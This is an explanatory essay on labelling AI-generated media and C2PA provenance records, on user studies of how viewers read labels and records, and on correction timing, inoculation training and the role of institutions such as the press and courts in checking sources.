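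For the final step, the label should state what to conclude. "AI-generated" leaves viewers to work out whether the event happened, and Meta's "AI info" is even less informative. Meta adopted that wording after users complained that "Made with AI" had wrongly flagged their pictures. "This event did not take place" would be clearer for the fabricated laugh. But software can apply an AI label automatically when it detects a machine-readable mark, while somebody has to establish that an event never happened. A practical compromise would be to label all synthetic media by how it was made and have fact-checkers add a stronger notice to the most widely shared fakes.

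Platforms could label more synthetic items by also using software that detects signs of AI in the picture itself, but such software makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 30% of items were synthetic, it would correctly label 285 of every 1,000 items and wrongly label 35, so about one label in nine would be false. Most of the people Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed said that even occasional errors would reduce users' trust in labels, which would make correct labels less effective too. If one of the 35 were the journalist's recording of the laugh, the politician could cite the platform's label to support his denial.

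## Provenance records, corrections and institutions that check sources

The journalist who filmed the politician's laugh could use a provenance record to answer a false denial or a platform's mistaken AI label. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that describes how the file was captured, made and edited. People often forget a source or never store it in memory, but a voter can look up the record months later. The record helps only if it is still attached to the file and someone opens it and understands what it proves.

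### How a C2PA record works

Most such records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Google, OpenAI and TikTok are among the companies that use it. C2PA has published a guide for non-specialists that explains how the standard works.

When the journalist films the laugh, the camera computes a hash of the footage, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one pixel. It adds statements about the footage, such as when it was recorded and on what device. The camera then signs the hash and the statements together with a private key, a secret number that it never reveals. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging it would require the private key.

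Next, an editor trims the clip. If the editing program supports the standard, it creates a second signed bundle that lists the trim and includes the first bundle. C2PA advises programs to do this only at significant points, such as when the editor exports the finished clip, partly because a shorter history is easier to check. If the editor joins several clips, the program lists each one as an ingredient.

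When a reader opens the clip, an app recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. It then shows a small icon that the reader can tap to see the clip's history.

A file can lose its provenance record. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip provenance signals from files after people upload them. The standard therefore lets apps use an invisible watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the picture, to find a stored copy of the record. But Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that skilled attackers can remove watermarks too.

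### What a record proves

An intact record proves that a particular signer vouched for the file's history and that nobody has changed the file since. Its value as evidence depends on the signer, and C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. A valid signature doesn't show that a scene is real, because a propaganda office can sign a file that shows a staged one.

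*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) likewise points out that valid credentials do not verify that the event in a picture took place. The journalist's record would be strong evidence that a camera recorded the laugh, but it would not show whether the politician was laughing at the question about the hospital or at a joke someone made just before. The log would show the editor's trim, but not whether it changed the meaning.

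Someone can play a deepfake on a screen and film it with a camera that signs its footage, so a valid signature does not prove that the scene was real. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional. Young and colleagues add that a conventional camera without an internet connection needs secure hardware to protect the signing process if its records are to deserve high confidence.

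They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, an ally of the politician could use an AI tool to change a patch of wallpaper in the genuine clip, then circulate the new version with an accurate record that mentions AI. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edits are, so that in this case they could see that AI had altered the wallpaper but not the face.

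### What viewers conclude from a record

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested provenance records with 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw nine posts in an imitation of Twitter and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with a claim about each picture or video. Five claims were accurate and four were misleading. They then rated the same posts again with C2PA records.

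About half the participants saw only intact records. The others also saw some marked "incomplete", meaning that the record had missed an edit, or "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with it. Nobody explained these terms to them. The table shows how much agreement changed:

| Record | Accurate claims | Misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed with only intact records | +0.02 | −0.35 |
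| Intact, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Intact records lowered belief in misleading claims but not in accurate ones, so people became better at telling them apart. The AI labels that Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested did not have this effect. The records worked best on composite pictures, because they showed the original images. Belief in the claims about those pictures fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

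Records were less useful for genuine pictures with false captions. One post used an authentic photograph of a meteor that seemed to plunge into a volcano but probably fell about 10 kilometres away. Among posts meant to intrigue people, the published averages imply that agreement with claims about unaltered pictures rose by about 0.2 points, whether the claims were accurate or misleading. Some viewers seem to have taken proof of a picture's history as support for its caption.

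Faulty records also led people to doubt genuine posts. Agreement with a genuine news article's claim fell 0.43 points further when the article's record was incomplete than when it was intact. A record can be incomplete just because someone cropped a photograph in an old program. Feng and colleagues conclude that users confuse the credibility of the record with that of the content.

Everyone rated the posts without records first, so some of the changes in the table may come from rating the same post twice. The comparison between the two versions of the news article avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Participants had also just learned where to click, but in an ordinary feed many people would never open the record. Participants asked for something they could take in at a glance.

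### Adoption in cameras, phones and platforms

Several recent cameras can create C2PA records. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and models from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its system to individual photographers. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers still images but not video, so a journalist could use it to authenticate a photograph of the laugh but not the clip.

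Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. Gregory works for the human rights organisation WITNESS, contributed to C2PA's assessment of possible harms, and received a briefing from Apple before the launch.

The phone's camera sensor signs the raw data before any software alters the pixels. If the owner later "develops" this digital negative, Apple's servers check the signature, process the data just enough to make a viewable picture, and sign the result. The owner can show this picture beside an edited version. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so trust in a photograph does not depend on who took it, which matters to people who film abuses. But owners have to switch the mode on before taking the picture, and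 many newsworthy events happen without warning.

Platforms often remove the provenance records that cameras add. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep and display these records where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones sold in the state must let users add provenance data. Young and colleagues worry that the platform rule may also lead companies to display older kinds of metadata, which anyone can edit.

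### Honest footage without a record

Marking genuine material with capture records has an advantage over marking synthetic material with AI labels. An honest photographer usually has a reason to keep a capture record, while someone who wants to deceive has a reason to remove an AI label. The disadvantage is that people may suspect honest footage that has no record.

If s is the share of items that are synthetic, r is the share of genuine items with a capture record, and no synthetic item has one, then:

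P(synthetic | no record) = s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − r)]

If 30% of items are synthetic, the results are:

| Genuine items with a record | Genuine items without one, per 1,000 items | Chance that an item without a record is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | .30 |
| 10% | 630 | .32 |
| 50% | 350 | .46 |
| 95% | 35 | .90 |

As AI labelling spreads, an item without a label is more likely to be genuine, but as capture records spread, an item without a record is more likely to be synthetic. When 95% of honest clips carry a record, viewers have good reason to doubt the few that don't, even though these may come from people with old phones or from witnesses who removed the record for their own safety. If platforms also labelled 95% of synthetic items, an item with neither a label nor a record would have a 30% chance of being synthetic, the same as if neither system existed.

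In its guide, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without a record, and says it does not intend to create a two-tier system. The calculation suggests that two tiers will be hard to avoid if the standard succeeds. Adoption is low today, so a missing record means very little, but a politician could still ask why the journalist's clip doesn't have one. Feng and colleagues did not test how persuasive that question would be, because every post in their second round had some kind of record.

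### When a correction should arrive

A correction can reach people before, during or after they see a false claim. In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested all three timings on 2,683 participants, who read true and false headlines. A "true" or "false" tag appeared just before, alongside or just after each headline. A week later, participants judged the same headlines without tags. Those who had seen tags after the headlines misjudged about 25% fewer headlines than people who had never seen tags. The reduction was 9% for tags alongside the headline and 6% for tags beforehand.

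This may be compatible with research on the sleeper effect, in which disbelief faded mainly when people learned the reason for distrust after the message. Belief can rise from a low starting point and still end up lower than an early warning would have left it. The materials also differed, since a headline contains little argument to persuade the reader. The tag appeared within moments, perhaps while readers still remembered their own guess, and may have worked as feedback on it. A fact-check of the politician's clip is more likely to arrive hours or days later.

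A platform that already knows a clip is fake could show a notice on the first frame and another when the clip ends. The first would discourage viewers from basing an opinion on the clip, and the second would let them check whether their impression was right. Brashier and colleagues did not test this combination, or any notices on video.

### Repeating the claim with its correction

People also need to remember a correction when they remember the claim. If a colleague mentions the politician's laugh, the laugh cues what the voter remembers next, and a general reminder about false stories is only loosely connected to that cue. A better correction would be "The video of him laughing at the hospital question is fake. AI generated it, and he answered without laughing." This links the claim to its source and tells people what really happened, which they would otherwise not know.

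In 2017, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that corrections reduced a false claim's influence more when they explicitly repeated the claim than when they did not. Fact-checkers had once worried that repeating a false claim would strengthen it. Repetition is still risky if people later forget the correction, as the older adults in Skurnik's experiment did after three days, so the claim and its correction should appear together every time. A headline such as "Did he laugh at the hospital closure?" makes the claim more familiar without answering the question.

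### Asking where it came from

Changing how a question is asked can reduce people's source errors without giving them any new information. Dodson and Johnson showed in 1993 that people were more likely to claim they had seen things they had only read about when they answered yes or no than when they had to consider each possible source. The later eyewitness experiment with a misleading text found the same pattern.

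People can answer a yes-or-no question like "Did he laugh at the closure?" from familiarity. A question that lists possible sources, like "Where did you see that: on the news, on a parody account, in an AI video, or are you not sure?", makes them look for evidence about the source. A platform could ask the second kind of question before someone shares a clip. But it would do little for someone who never noticed the label, and it may not help people distinguish near-identical pictures like those in *Synthetic Human Memories*.

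### Does training improve judgement or only raise suspicion?

Inoculation training shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they recognise them later. In the online game *Bad News*, players pose as producers of fake news. Early studies found that players rated false news as less reliable after playing, but this could reflect either better discrimination between true and false news or a stricter criterion for judging any news reliable.

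In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to check whether players got better at telling true items from false ones or just answered "false" more often. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not help people tell them apart. Players called more items false, including true ones. In 2025, Almog Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants, finding better discrimination and no general shift towards answering "false". Their team included researchers who had helped develop inoculation training, but their analysis was much larger. The evidence therefore leans towards some benefit, though not from every game.

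A benefit found in a test may also shrink when people are scrolling. *Origin Lens* (2026), which proposes a phone app for checking images, cites a 2025 study by Sze Yuh Nina Wang and colleagues whose title reports "limited effectiveness" for inoculation in a social media feed.

Media-literacy advice can improve judgement and raise suspicion at the same time. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. The tips lowered belief in both false and mainstream headlines, but more for the false ones. In the 2025 trial, digital-literacy interventions improved people's ability to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real ones. LeeYouk notes that some kinds of training and assistance improved detection in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues.

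Training people to spot visible faults will become less useful as generators stop making them. Advice to investigate the source should stay useful for longer. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found that professional fact-checkers quickly leave an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it, whereas historians and students often stay to study the page. The fact-checkers' method works only if somebody reliable has already looked into the source.

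### The press, courts and science as "cultural frontal lobes"

Marcia Johnson calls this wider checking institutional reality monitoring. In 1998 she wrote about reality monitoring in cultures as well as individuals, and in her 2002 column she described institutions such as the media, courts and universities as "our cultural frontal lobes". People with frontal lobe damage sometimes confabulate, meaning they produce false memories without intending to deceive, and they may not realise anything is wrong.

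Johnson describes several ways institutions maintain their standards. Journalism schools and licensing exams teach newcomers what counts as adequate evidence. Professions publish guidelines and articles about common errors. Institutions also check one another, as when a court hears a case against a therapist or a journalist. She asks whether society relies too heavily on courts to do checks that professions should do themselves.

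She also warns that "an unhealthy skepticism would be as counterproductive as no skepticism at all". To function, both individuals and cultures need checks that people can assume are working.

Johnson (2007), in *Reality monitoring and the media*, adds that the public and the media may influence each other. People's trust or cynicism affects how they process the news, which may in turn affect how carefully the media check themselves and other institutions. For example, if readers think all footage is equally worthless, a newspaper gains little by paying someone to verify a clip.

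Mitchell applied this account to fake news in 2017. Her examples show how an outsider can imitate or corrupt a checking institution. Governments have paid for news stories that promoted their policies, drug companies have secretly sponsored imitation medical journals, and fake peer reviews have led real journals to retract hundreds of papers. A reader who checks only whether a claim appeared in a journal would miss the imitation journals and the fake reviews. Generative AI makes such imitations easier to produce, since one person can now create the articles, staff photographs and videos for a news outlet that doesn't exist.

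### What transfers from minds to institutions

Some findings about individual memory should apply to institutions because both must infer where something came from using incomplete evidence. Editors as well as viewers struggle to tell similar sources apart. The standard of proof should depend on how much harm an error would do, so a criminal court rightly demands stronger evidence than a newspaper's live blog. A newsroom that doesn't record who supplied a clip may be unable to find out later, like a viewer who never connected the clip with its label.

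The comparison with frontal lobes is otherwise mostly an analogy. Unlike frontal lobes, institutions have owners, budgets and rivals, and they can sometimes profit from an error. Voters can also dismiss a newspaper they don't trust. Even when an institution reaches the right verdict, its fact-check can fail at the same steps as an AI label.

Institutions can also check a claim independently, which a single mind does poorly. Suppose each of two newsrooms mistakenly accepts one fake in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one fake in a hundred. But if the second newsroom just repeats the first one's report, both will still accept one in ten, and readers will think they have two confirmations. For the politician's clip, a second outlet adds most if it finds another witness or another recording.

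### Do trusted checkers help?

Most of the direct evidence on fact-checkers comes from written claims. In 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans, published in 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28%. The labels still reduced belief by about 13% among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, so checkers can help even people who distrust them, though trust makes them more effective. These figures measure only belief in false headlines, not whether people became better at recognising true ones.

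The evidence for trusted checkers is weaker with synthetic media. The checker's identity made little difference overall in the Dutch experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, and the fact-check of the fake Nancy Pelosi video did not restore opinions of her.

A checker that is open about its methods may also lose some trust. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed disclosures about a news organisation's use of AI led readers to check sources more, but to trust the organisation less and subscribe less. If readers checked because the disclosure gave them good reason to, some loss of trust may be healthy. But the loss also gives newsrooms an incentive to disclose less.

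A field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* suggests that suspicion of news can still lead people to a source they know. In the study, reported in 2025, Filipe Campante and colleagues showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted news less, including news from *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but they visited its website about 2.5% more often over the following days and were slightly more likely to still subscribe five months later. When fakes are hard to spot, an outlet that checks footage can become more valuable to readers even if they trust it less. However, the participants already read the newspaper, and the researchers did not measure whether it helped them judge pictures correctly.
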